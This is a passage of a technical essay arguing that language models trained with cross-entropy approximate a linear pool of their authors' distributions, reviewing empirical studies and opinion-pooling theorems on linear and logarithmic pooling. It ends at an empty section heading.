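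Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the limit seems mild in practice. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that with $D\ge2$ a layer can give the most likely token in every context almost exactly the right probability. Izzo tested the whole distribution by fitting unrestricted vectors, with $D=2{,}560$, to the frequencies in all the sampled contexts. The fit was far closer to those frequencies than any Pythia model was, so the size of the output layer cannot explain the models' distance from them. One reservation is that the fit involved only 84,000 predictions, while the models had to make about 300 billion in training.

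The output layer may do more damage by slowing down training. The error signal for each prediction has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the layer compresses it to $D$ numbers before it reaches the rest of the network. *Lost in Backpropagation* finds that this compression removes 95–99% of the signal's norm in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

Another experiment there uses an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A network with $D=576$ can in principle represent this language almost perfectly, and it learned the language when there were few symbols. With the largest vocabularies, up to 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate tried, although each symbol occurred about 300 times. A network may therefore fail to match the pool even when it is able to represent the pool.

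### Shared parameters and limited capacity

According to the formula for context weights, an author who never writes a context has no effect on the prediction for that context. But a network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so training on one person's text about one subject can change its predictions about another subject.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found a clear case of this interference. They trained a network with 11.5 million parameters on web text, where "he" is more common than "she" overall, and tested it on sentences such as "Sue cried because", where "she" is the natural next pronoun. By step 925, the network gave "she" a higher probability than "he" in 94% of test sentences with girls' names. By the end of training, at step 4,400, it did so in almost none of them, although it still got boys' names right and the training data still contained the evidence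 for "she".

This result contradicts the pooling account for small networks. After "Sue cried because", people who write about girls should have nearly all the weight, but the network followed everyone's general use of "he". The change was less extreme than the accuracy figures suggest, since on a separate set of prompts the final networks made "she" about 0.6 times as likely as "he" on average. Still, Li and Sreedhar could not reliably restore the rule by adding text that supports it, even when that text was three times as dense as in a corpus of children's stories from which the same network learned the rule permanently.

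Among the public Pythia models, smaller models lost more of the rule, and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. Izzo's measurements fit this pattern, since the match in a single context rose and fell much more during training at 70 million parameters than at 12 billion. Izzo links this to other work from 2026 that found updates for different examples conflict more in small networks. Today's large models should have less trouble with a rule this common, but they may still have trouble with rarer patterns.

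### Conflicting statements

When sources give two conflicting answers equally often, the linear pool assigns both the same probability. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote two biographies for each of 1,000 invented people, identical except for the university or the employer. They further trained four existing models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on these biographies and 1,000 others without conflicts. In two examples they give, the competing answers had probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and 0.39 and 0.40. These splits are almost even, as expected under linear pooling, but 16% to 21% of the probability went to answers found in neither biography.

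Models can differ greatly in how strongly they respond to frequency. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained models on 40 sentences about each person and varied in five steps how often each of two candidates appeared with a keyword. In all nine runs, the models' preference moved towards the more frequent candidate, but the average slope was 0.531 for a Ministral model and only 0.054 for a Llama model. The experiment measured preferences on later questions rather than the probability of repeating the training sentences, so it is only an indirect test of pooling. Even so, a tenfold difference between models trained on the same frequencies is hard to explain by the data alone.

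Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether truth has any advantage over frequency. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability, out of the total for that solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. These are the results at 86 million parameters:

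| Incorrect solutions for each correct one | Correct share under the pool | Measured correct share |
|---|---|---|
| One, always from the same false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| One random error | 50% | 56.3% to 59.0%, depending on the set of problems |
| Two random errors | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors | 20% | 36.1% |

The network reproduced a consistent falsehood almost in proportion to its frequency. Some of the remaining gap arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and when solutions were of equal length, the correct share was 49.3%. But the network gave random errors clearly less probability than their frequency warranted. This suggests that networks pool authors with consistent opposing views roughly as the theory predicts, but give too little weight to authors whose mistakes follow no pattern.

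Krestnikov's original explanation was compression, in that one correct rule covers every problem, but a network has to memorise random errors one at a time. Two experiments meant to confirm this did not, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as a motivation for the work.

In a further experiment, which error appeared depended on one visible digit in the problem, so the network could predict it. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share of correct answers on new problems fell to between 43% and 45%. The data cannot show whether these models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less confident in the correct one.

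Results from small networks are harder to interpret. With 3.5 million parameters, the correct share against random errors was only 18.6%. But a network of that size trained only on correct solutions reached just 64.1% on a related test, so it gave much of its probability to answers absent from its training data.

Krestnikov also shows why other studies may overstate models' preference for truth: they usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If a pool gives the correct answer 50% and divides the rest equally among 12 errors, the correct answer beats each error by 50% to about 4%, although the pool does not favour truth. In Krestnikov's experiment, the correct answer won 87% of such comparisons, but its actual share was 59%.

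### Inferring the source of a text

Context weights require a model to use the opening of a text as evidence about who wrote it. Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this in *Learning Source Structure* with artificial sources for which they could compute the optimal prediction. In their simplest case, half of the sequences came from a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.2 and half from a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.8, equivalent to two authors with equal weight and a vocabulary of two tokens. After a single 1, the second coin's weight should rise to 0.8, so the probability of another 1 should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

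A two-layer transformer followed the optimal prediction closely at every position. Over 256 tokens, its total loss was 2.293 bits lower than that of a similar network trained on coins with every possible bias. In theory, having only two possible coins should lower the loss by 2.290 bits.

Feder and Urbanke then mixed three kinds of source with 64 symbols each, without labels. After four tokens, four-layer networks averaged 0.0025 and 0.0052 bits of extra loss in two runs, compared with about 0.019 bits for two-layer networks. Sources with a hidden structure were harder. With one of these, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a method that ignored the structure, even after 1,024 tokens, and only eight-layer networks with more training came close to the optimum. A real corpus has far more authors than this experiment had sources, and their differences are subtler.

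Labels in the training data can make a network match the average less closely. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five binary choices. They trained some networks without labels and others on data in which half of the sentences began with labels that revealed up to five of the choices. They then tested all the networks on unlabelled sentences.

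After five tokens, simple classifiers could partly identify the grammar from the internal state of a network trained without labels, but they did no better than chance on networks trained with three or five labels. Most of this difference disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. Given a five-token opening to complete, the network trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the network trained with three labels and 0% for the one trained with five. With 25-token openings, the labelled networks did at least as well as the unlabelled one.

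The average next-token loss was almost the same for all these networks, including at the fifth position, so a low average loss does not guarantee that a network weights its sources well. Developers sometimes put a web address before each training document, and if real text behaves like these grammars, this could make a model worse at working out the source of a short prompt.

### Calibration after later training

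A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. A model that matches the pool is calibrated on its training distribution, but so is one that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency, so calibration alone doesn't show that a model matches the pool. Higuchi and colleagues found that calibration error fell during pretraining, whether or not the data had labels.

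Later training changes the target. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations, often still with cross-entropy, so the optimum becomes a pool of the people who wrote the examples. They then use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn high rewards, regardless of how often people write them.

Training after pretraining can damage calibration. The 2025 paper on hallucination by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after later training. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the effect may differ in size in newer models, whose developers use much more reinforcement learning.

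Izzo, citing recent evidence, says the main benefit of later training is a better chance of a useful answer on the first attempt. A model can achieve that by moving probability from many acceptable answers to a few, which takes its probabilities further from the authors' frequencies. So if a chat assistant completes "The ruling was" with "fair" 95% of the time, that is little evidence about how many people in its pretraining data wrote "fair".

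## What linear pooling satisfies and what it gives up

Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards the linear pool whether or not averaging is a good way to merge people's opinions. Linear pools are the only pooling rules that satisfy two simple axioms together, but they violate two others that many theorists find attractive.

### Axioms about single events

An *event* is any set of outcomes, such as "the next word is 'unfair' or 'expected'". A pooling rule has *eventwise independence* if the pooled probability of an event $E$ depends only on the members' probabilities for that event:

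$$P(E)=f_E\big(P_1(E),\dots,P_n(E)\big)$$

The function $f_E$ may differ between events. For the two columnists, the axiom means that the pooled probability of "fair" depends only on how often A and B each write "fair". It would still be 0.41 if B wrote "biased" instead of "unfair".

The *marginalization property* requires that merging some outcomes and then pooling give the same result as pooling and then merging. Dietrich and List cite a 1981 proof by the statistician Kevin McConway that this property is equivalent to eventwise independence.

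*Unanimity preservation* requires the pool to keep the probabilities its members agree on. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish a global version, which applies only when the members agree about everything, from a stronger local version, which applies to any single event they agree on. Linear pools satisfy both. If every author ends a sentence about the capital of France with "Paris" 97% of the time, so does the optimal model, however much the authors differ in the other 3%.

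*Zero preservation* requires the pool to give an event zero probability if every member does. Linear pooling satisfies this, so a model at the exact optimum would never write a text that none of its authors could have written, though real networks can only approach that optimum.

### Why only averages pass

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved the central theorem about linear pooling. If there are at least three outcomes and a pooling rule accepts every possible combination of distributions, then the rule is eventwise independent and preserves unanimity if and only if it is a linear pool with fixed weights. The theorem also holds with zero preservation in place of unanimity preservation.

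The result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow a different formula for every word. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a short proof that it doesn't, which works by moving probability from one word to another. Let $X$ be the list of all the authors' probabilities for "fair", with one number per author, and let $Y$ be the same list for "unfair". If "expected" is the only other word, its list is $1-X-Y$. The pooled probabilities must sum to one:

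$$f_{\text{fair}}(X)+f_{\text{unfair}}(Y)+f_{\text{expected}}(1-X-Y)=1$$

Now suppose every author stops writing "fair" and writes "unfair" instead. By zero preservation, "fair" has a pooled probability of zero, so

$$f_{\text{unfair}}(X+Y)+f_{\text{expected}}(1-X-Y)=1$$

The term for "expected" is the same in both equations, because nobody changed how often they write it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

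$$f_{\text{unfair}}(X+Y)=f_{\text{fair}}(X)+f_{\text{unfair}}(Y)$$

Setting $Y$ to zero shows that $f_{\text{unfair}}(X)=f_{\text{fair}}(X)$. The choice of words was arbitrary, so every word has the same function $f$, and $f(X+Y)=f(X)+f(Y)$. Multiplying one author's probability by any fraction therefore multiplies that author's contribution to the pool by the same fraction. Since $f$ is also never negative, it never decreases as the author's probability rises, so each author's contribution must be a fixed weight times the author's probability. The weights sum to one because the pooled probabilities do.

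The theorem rules out giving an author more weight for some words than for others in the same context. If A had all the weight for "fair" and B had all the weight for "unfair", the pooled probabilities would be 0.80, 0.80 and 0.18, which sum to 1.78 rather than 1. Dietrich and List regret this restriction because people are rarely equally good judges of everything. Language models partly avoid it, since an author's weight can be large in contexts about law and small in contexts about cooking.

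The proof requires a third word to hold fixed, so it fails when there are only two outcomes. An author's probability for one outcome then determines the probability for the other, so even the logarithmic pool is eventwise independent.

Dropping zero preservation adds only a few more rules. Wagner reports that an eventwise independent rule must then have the form

$$P(y)=\sum_iw_iP_i(y)+\Big(1-\sum_iw_i\Big)R(y)$$

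where $R$ is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the authors. Label smoothing is a rule of this kind, with $R$ uniform over the vocabulary. Strangely, some weights can be negative. With three words, a weight of −0.5 on A and a uniform $R$ turn A's (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) into (0.10, 0.49, 0.41), so that A's favourite word becomes the least likely. Requiring the pooled probability to rise, or at least not fall, when all the authors' probabilities rise excludes such cases.

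Wagner also describes a later result for probabilities that must come from a finite list, such as whole percentages. In that case, the only rules that meet both axioms are *dictatorships*, which always return one particular member's distribution. Averaging fails because the average of 41% and 42% is not a whole percentage, and rounding can stop the results from summing to one. Computers store numbers precisely enough that this makes little practical difference to a language model.

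### Merging and splitting outcomes

Because of the marginalization property, the linear pool doesn't depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we merge "unfair" and "expected" into a single outcome, "something other than fair", A gives it 0.20 and B gives it 0.98. Their average is 0.59, which is also the sum of the pooled probabilities of "unfair" and "expected", and "fair" stays at 0.41. Under the logarithmic pool, the same merger would lower "fair" from 0.29 to 0.22.

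Splitting an outcome is just as harmless. If a tokenizer cut "unfair" into "un" and "fair", the optimal model would reach the word in two steps, and the context weights would change between them, but the product of the two probabilities would still be 0.41. In general, the optimal probability of a whole text is the average of the authors' probabilities for it, weighted by document share. This average doesn't depend on the tokenizer, though the choice of tokenizer may make it easier or harder to learn.

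The same holds for properties of whole texts. Suppose A and B wrote equal numbers of articles about courts, and 30% of A's and 60% of B's criticise the judge. Then 45% of the optimal model's articles about courts would criticise the judge. This figure depends only on those two percentages and each author's share of the articles.

Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for wanting eventwise independence. A committee can pool one question at a time, and nobody can manipulate the result by adding or removing questions. In their example, adding "hail" to the possible events cannot change the group's probability of snow. Likewise, adding synonyms for "unfair" to a vocabulary would not change the optimal probability of "fair".

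They also think the axiom is implausible for artificial combinations of events. It seems odd that the group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, and not on their probabilities for snow and for wind. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) therefore lets a group leave such combinations off its agenda. On some of these smaller agendas, non-linear rules also satisfy the axiom. A language model can't leave combinations out, because it gives a probability to every text, and therefore to every combination of statements that a text could contain.

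### When the evidence arrives

A rule is *externally Bayesian* if updating every member's opinion on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating. Dietrich and List's main argument for the axiom is that if the order matters, someone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion.

Suppose A and B have equal weight after "The ruling was", and we learn that the next word is not "unfair". If we pool first, "fair" has probability 0.41 and "expected" has 0.18, so the updated probability of "fair" is 0.41/0.59, or 0.695. If we update first, A's probability of "fair" is 0.80/0.98, or 0.816, and B's is 0.02/0.20, or 0.10, which average to 0.458.

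The difference comes from the weights. Writing out the pool-first calculation for evidence $E$ gives

$$\bar P(y\mid E)=\frac{\sum_iw_iP_i(E)\,P_i(y\mid E)}{\sum_jw_jP_j(E)}$$

This is still an average of the authors' updated distributions, but each author's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that author gave to the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Howard Raiffa (1968). Here A gave the evidence a probability of 0.98 and B gave it 0.20, so their new weights are 0.98/1.18 and 0.20/1.18.

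| Procedure | A's weight after the evidence | B's weight after the evidence | Probability of "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update, then pool with the old weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| Update, then pool with the new weights | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0.695 |
| Pool, then update | 0.831 (implied) | 0.169 (implied) | 0.695 |

With fixed weights, pooling before updating on evidence seldom gives the same result as pooling afterward. For two people, the results agree only if one person has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same probability, or both give the outcome the same probability once they have the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this theorem to Albert Madansky (1964). The results therefore agree in every case only if the linear pool is a dictatorship, with all the weight on one person.

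Dictatorships are the only eventwise independent rules that commute with conditioning. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, point out that any rule that commutes with conditioning must preserve zeros. If all the members give an event zero probability, learning that it didn't happen changes none of their opinions, so it can't change the pool either. The pool must therefore already give the event zero probability. By the characterisation theorem, an eventwise independent rule that preserves zeros is a linear pool, and a linear pool commutes with conditioning only if it is a dictatorship.

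An optimal language model avoids the problem because its context weights change after every token, as Raiffa's result requires. All the model's predictions are conditional probabilities from a single distribution over texts, so they cannot contradict one another. If a program stops the model from writing "unfair" and rescales the other probabilities, the probability of "fair" correctly rises to 0.695.

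External Bayesianity still fails in the form that holds the authors' shares fixed. Suppose an editor bans the word "unfair", and both columnists comply without changing the relative frequencies of their other words. If they still write equal numbers of sentences beginning "The ruling was", "fair" will come next in 45.8% of them, and a model trained on the new text will assign it that probability. So a model retrained on authors who have all adapted to some news can differ from an older model conditioned on the same news, because conditioning also shifts weight towards the authors who gave the news a higher probability.

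Merging finished models with the same weights at every token has a similar fault, which is why the advertising auction could produce a "Gamma Resort".

Russell and colleagues show how fixed weights can cost a betting group money. Half of a company's board thinks an anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half thinks the reverse. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. A broker offers the board a \$20,000 bet that returns \$37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a probability of 5/9, which makes the bet worth about \$20,560, so the board accepts.

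Suppose the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a second bet that costs \$18,000 and returns \$37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability of that failure is 1/2, which makes the bet worth \$18,500, so the board accepts again. It has now paid \$38,000 and will get back \$37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. The broker has a matching offer for the case where the anvil factory succeeds.

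The board would have turned down the second bet if it had changed its members' weights after the failure. The members who were pessimistic about anvils gave the failure a probability of 2/3, so their weight should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. These members are optimistic about balloons, so the pooled probability that the balloon factory fails becomes 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the second bet is worth only about \$16,400.

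Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that weights should stay fixed. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday, then read in the newspaper that she did. The one who thought a win likely now has the better track record and should arguably count for more in predicting today's race. They conclude that failing the axiom is not a devastating objection to linear pooling.

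This defence fits forecasters better than authors. A forecaster gains weight by having expected what happened, but an author gains weight in a language model by being likely to have written the context. If a prompt opens with a false claim, authors who would make that claim gain weight.

### Unrelated claims become correlated

Suppose one author affirms each of two unrelated claims, say that a court's ruling was fair and that a new bridge is ugly, with probability 0.9, and another affirms each with probability 0.1. Each author treats the claims as independent, so the first affirms both with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01. With equal weights, the pooled probability of both claims together is 0.41. The pooled probability of each claim on its own is 0.5, so if the claims were independent in the pool, the probability of both would be only 0.25.

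*Independence preservation* requires two events to be independent in the pool if every member considers them independent. Let the authors' weights be $w$ and $1-w$, their probabilities for one claim $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their probabilities for the other $b_1$ and $b_2$. The pool misses independence by

$$\bar P(\text{both})-\bar P(\text{one})\,\bar P(\text{other})=w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)$$

In the example, the gap is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.16. It is zero only if one author has all the weight or the authors agree about at least one of the claims. With more than two authors, the gap is the covariance between their probabilities for the two claims. It can then be zero even when they disagree about both, if those who like the ruling are no more likely than others to dislike the bridge.

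The correlation lets one stated view predict another. Once a text says the ruling was fair, the probability that it will also call the bridge ugly rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5, or 0.82. This is because the first statement raises one author's weight to 0.9, and that author usually calls the bridge ugly. A model that continues a user's text may therefore attribute opinions to the user on subjects the user never mentioned, based on what similar authors tend to write.

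Trained networks do learn such correlations. Feder and Urbanke's network learned a correlation between successive coin tosses, although the tosses of any one coin were independent.

The correlation is accurate as a prediction about text, because the two statements occur together more often than chance would suggest, but it can be absurd as an opinion about the world. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Bill, who thinks a biased coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads and rain has a 7/10 chance, and Sue, who puts the chances at 3/5 and 2/5. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. Their equal-weight pool gives rain a probability of 0.55, which falls to 0.49 if the coin lands heads. One coin toss is poor evidence of skill with the weather, so it is hard to defend this drop by saying that heads makes Sue look like the better forecaster.

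Elkin and Pettigrew also show that a bookmaker can exploit Bill and Sue. Bill and Sue sell four bets, each paying \$1,000 on a different combination of coin and weather. They price two of the bets using the pooled probabilities of those combinations, and the other two by multiplying the pooled probabilities of coin and weather, because they believe coin and weather are still independent. The four prices add up to \$947.50, and exactly one of the bets must pay out, so Bill and Sue are certain to lose \$52.50.

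This loss comes from using two inconsistent sets of numbers. If Bill and Sue had priced all four bets from the pool, the total would have been exactly \$1,000. A language model that samples from one distribution over texts also avoids this inconsistency, although the distribution contains a correlation that neither Bill nor Sue believes in.

### How many rules preserve independence

Robert Laddaga criticised linear pooling on these grounds in 1977, arguing that theory usually determines in advance which events are independent. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied by proving that if there are at least three outcomes, a rule that is eventwise independent, preserves zeros and preserves independence must be a dictatorship. A group that wants to preserve independence therefore has to give up much more than averaging.

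In 1984 Wagner showed that eventwise independent rules in general conflict with preserving independence, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships. Russell and colleagues give the condition for this kind of result as at least five possible outcomes. Christian Genest and Wagner went further in 1987, showing that with five or more outcomes, a broad class of reasonable-looking rules can preserve independence only by always following a single expert. With four or fewer outcomes, some other rules also preserve it. Dietrich and List note that the 1987 result covers every non-dictatorial linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pool, so this failure gives no reason to prefer one of those families to another.

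Lehrer and Wagner also argue that the axiom is not worth keeping, because independence is often a numerical coincidence. Suppose someone gives four racehorses probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9 of winning. The probability that the first or second horse wins is 2/3, and the probability that the second or third wins is 1/3. Both events happen only if the second horse wins, which has probability 2/9. This is the product of 2/3 and 1/3, so the events are independent, but the person who chose the probabilities is unlikely to notice or care.

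The events are also independent for a second person who swaps the probabilities of the first and third horses. In the equal-weight pool, each event has probability 1/2, but both together still have probability 2/9 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. The pool therefore loses the independence both people agreed on, though this doesn't seem to harm either of them.

The coin and the weather are a harder case, because Bill and Sue have good reason to think them unconnected. Dietrich and List accept that a rule need not preserve accidental independence, but they find it more plausible to require it to preserve independence that comes from the causal structure of the situation. A linear pool doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and neither does next-token training, which rewards a correlation in the text equally whether it comes from the world or from the mix of people who wrote about it.

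### Fair representation and accuracy

Dietrich and List accept linear pooling on procedural grounds because it represents members fairly, in that the group's view of an event depends only on the members' views of that event. They reject it on epistemic grounds, arguing that averaging doesn't properly combine the information behind the members' opinions.

Dietrich and List argue that if members differ only in how they interpret the same evidence, a good rule should be externally Bayesian, which fixed-weight averaging is not. Dietrich and List reject even unanimity preservation when members have separate evidence. Suppose each member of a climate panel starts out doubtful about some event and then raises their probability to 0.9 because of evidence that the others lack. Their combined evidence supports a figure above 0.9, but a linear pool can never exceed the highest probability any member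 gives, even if it weights better experts more heavily.

Defenders of linear pooling have replied with arguments about accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem that Pettigrew proved in 2019, where accuracy is measured by strictly proper scores such as the Brier score. If the group's distribution is not a weighted average of its members' distributions, there is another distribution that every member expects to be more accurate, so they would all agree to switch to it. If the group's distribution is a weighted average, no such alternative exists.

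Elkin and Pettigrew think this matters most when the pooled numbers represent a group to outsiders, for example in an article that summarises what Shakespeare scholars think about who wrote the plays. It has less force for someone who consults experts to form a personal opinion, because the experts don't have to approve of the result. The theorem therefore gives an epistemic argument for linear pooling in much the same situations where Dietrich and List would already accept it on procedural grounds.

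Another argument applies to people who consult experts. Elkin and Pettigrew describe three visitors to a county fair who guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms. It actually weighs 91. Their average squared error is 31.3, but the squared error of their average guess is only 21.8. The squared error of the equal-weight average is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. No other way of combining the guesses guarantees this for every possible true value. The guarantee depends on squared error, though. Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool is also never worse than the average member, as Razafindralambo and colleagues' result showed.

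There is also an argument on the other side about deferring to experts. Suppose an official with no opinion of her own would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if she heard only that one, and would take the average if she heard both. Let the experts' numbers be $E_1$ and $E_2$. When she hears only $E_1$, her probability should equal the average she expects to reach after hearing $E_2$ as well. This average can equal $E_1$ only if she expects $E_2$, on average, to equal $E_1$. By the same reasoning, if she hears only $E_2$, she must expect $E_1$ to equal it on average. It follows that the expected values of $E_1E_2$, $E_1^2$ and $E_2^2$ are all the same, and so

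$$\mathbb E\big[(E_1-E_2)^2\big]=\mathbb E[E_1^2]-2\,\mathbb E[E_1E_2]+\mathbb E[E_2^2]=0$$

She can therefore follow all three policies consistently only if she is certain that the experts will agree. Elkin and Pettigrew accept that this counts against linear pooling in exactly the cases where the county fair argument seems to support it, but they add that many other pooling rules have the same problem.

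Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who revises one opinion after hearing from a peer and then adjusts their other opinions to match. If this person uses linear pooling, their final opinions can also depend on the order in which they consult peers. Among the standard rules, only a multiplicative one avoids this.

Most of this debate is about combining beliefs, and an author's word frequencies are not beliefs. Pettigrew's theorem still applies to text if we replace an author's expected score with the model's average loss on that author's writing. If a model's prediction after some context is not a weighted average of its authors' distributions, some weighted average of them predicts every author better. For A and B, the equal-weight linear pool predicts each columnist better than the logarithmic pool does. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use, because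 even A's own distribution is a linear pool, with all the weight on A.

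## Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling

With fixed weights, the linear pool gives different probabilities depending on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool doesn't have this fault, but its probabilities depend on how we divide the possibilities into outcomes, which is a serious problem for text.

### Reversing the divergence

Cross-entropy training minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q)$, with the authors first and the model second. The logarithmic pool minimises the average with the order reversed. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* derives this by expanding the divergences and collecting terms:

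$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_i)=\sum_y Q(y)\log Q(y)-\sum_y Q(y)\log\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The weights drop out of the first sum because they add up to one. The product in the second sum is the authors' weighted geometric average for the token $y$. Let $Z$ be the total of these averages over all tokens. Each average is then $Z$ times the logarithmic pool's probability, so

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_i)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{log}})-\log Z$$

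Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero only when $Q$ is the logarithmic pool. The other term, $-\ln Z$, measures disagreement among the authors. A geometric average never exceeds the arithmetic average, so $Z$ is at most one, and it equals one only if every author with positive weight has the same distribution. For the two columnists, $Z$ is 0.433 and $-\ln Z$ is 0.837.

This divergence penalises $Q$ heavily for assigning probability to words that an author almost never uses, but only lightly for assigning little to an author's favourite word. This is why "expected", which both columnists sometimes use, is the most likely word in their equal-weight pool, (0.292, 0.292, 0.416).

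Logarithmic pooling also gives a minority's favourite word less probability than linear pooling does. If A has three quarters of the weight, B's word "unfair" has a probability of 0.215 in the linear pool and 0.092 in the logarithmic pool.

### The veto

Suppose A never writes "unfair" and writes "fair" 82% of the time instead. The geometric average for "unfair" is then zero, so the logarithmic pool becomes (0.416, 0, 0.584), although B still writes "unfair" 80% of the time. The linear pool would give the word 0.40. The logarithmic pool gives it zero probability whenever A has positive weight, however small.

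A literal logarithmic pool of everyone who wrote a large corpus would therefore exclude any word that even one author would never use in that context. It might exclude every word, leaving nothing to rescale. But very small probabilities have much less effect than zeros. If an author with a millionth of the weight gives a word a probability of $10^{-12}$ instead of one, the geometric average falls by only about 0.003%. Only an exact zero gives that author an absolute veto, and a softmax network never outputs an exact zero, so a logarithmic pool of trained models has no absolute vetoes.

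Engineers face the same choice when they combine data from sensors that track moving targets. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) reports that logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, while linear pooling is more sensitive to false alarms. If one sensor misses an aircraft, the aircraft can nearly disappear from a logarithmic pool, whereas a linear pool can retain a nonexistent aircraft that only one sensor reports.

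Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe a setting in which the veto is exactly right, though they acknowledge that theorists usually count it as a major defect. Several people start with the same distribution. Each learns a true fact that rules out some possibilities, updates on it and reports the whole resulting distribution. For example, one person learns that a fair die landed on an even number, and another learns that it landed on at least 4. The first gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each, and the second does the same for 4, 5 and 6.

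Together, their facts leave only 4 and 6 possible. The logarithmic pool gives each of these a probability of 1/2, whatever positive weights the two people have. The equal-weight linear pool still gives 1/6 to 2 and 1/6 to 5, although one person has ruled out 2 and the other has ruled out 5. Baccelli and Stewart prove that in this setting, logarithmic pooling is the only rule that always returns what someone who knew all the facts would believe. Linear pooling does so only when everyone has learned the same fact.

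The argument does not apply to word choice. If someone who has seen the die gives an outcome zero probability, that is conclusive evidence against the outcome, but a columnist who never writes "unfair" may just dislike the word.

### Shared evidence

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, as Dietrich and List prove in a few lines. Let $L(y)$ be how probable some evidence would be if the outcome were $y$. Updating a distribution on the evidence means multiplying each probability by $L(y)$ and rescaling. If every member updates first, the geometric average becomes

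$$\prod_i\big(P_i(y)L(y)\big)^{w_i}=L(y)^{w_1+\dots+w_n}\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}=L(y)\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}$$

If the group pools first and then updates, it also gets the right side, apart from rescaling. The weights sum to one, so the evidence counts exactly once.

Suppose again that A and B have equal weight and we learn that the next word is not "unfair". If we pool first, the probability of "fair" is 0.292/(0.292 + 0.416) = 0.413. If we update first, A gives "fair" 0.816 and "expected" 0.184, while B gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The geometric averages are 0.286 and 0.407, and rescaling gives "fair" 0.413 again. With the linear pool, the two orders gave different results, 0.695 and 0.458.

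The logarithmic pool also protects Russell and colleagues' company board from its sure loss, but it does so by making the board refuse a bet that every member would accept. The pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure for the anvil and balloon factories a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the broker's first bet is worth \$18,500, and the board refuses to pay \$20,000 for it. Each member would pay that price because each gives the event a probability of 5/9. The logarithmic pool preserves unanimity when members agree about everything, but not when they agree only about one event.

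If evidence only rules outcomes out, $L(y)$ is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that pooling therefore commutes with eliminating hypotheses even if the weights do not sum to one. With graded evidence, which only makes some outcomes more likely than others, the weights must sum to one for pooling to commute with updating.

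Rules other than the logarithmic pool can also satisfy external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List note that a rule's weights can even depend on the members' opinions, as long as the weights stay the same whenever shared evidence could turn one set of opinions into another. Christian Genest's 1984 characterisation of the logarithmic pool requires further technical axioms. One such condition, given in *Composite Bayesian inference*, is that the pooled probability of an outcome must depend, apart from rescaling, only on the outcome and the members' probabilities for it. Dietrich and List do not find the extra axioms compelling in themselves, so the logarithmic pool still lacks a characterisation as persuasive as the linear pool's.

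### How the outcomes are divided

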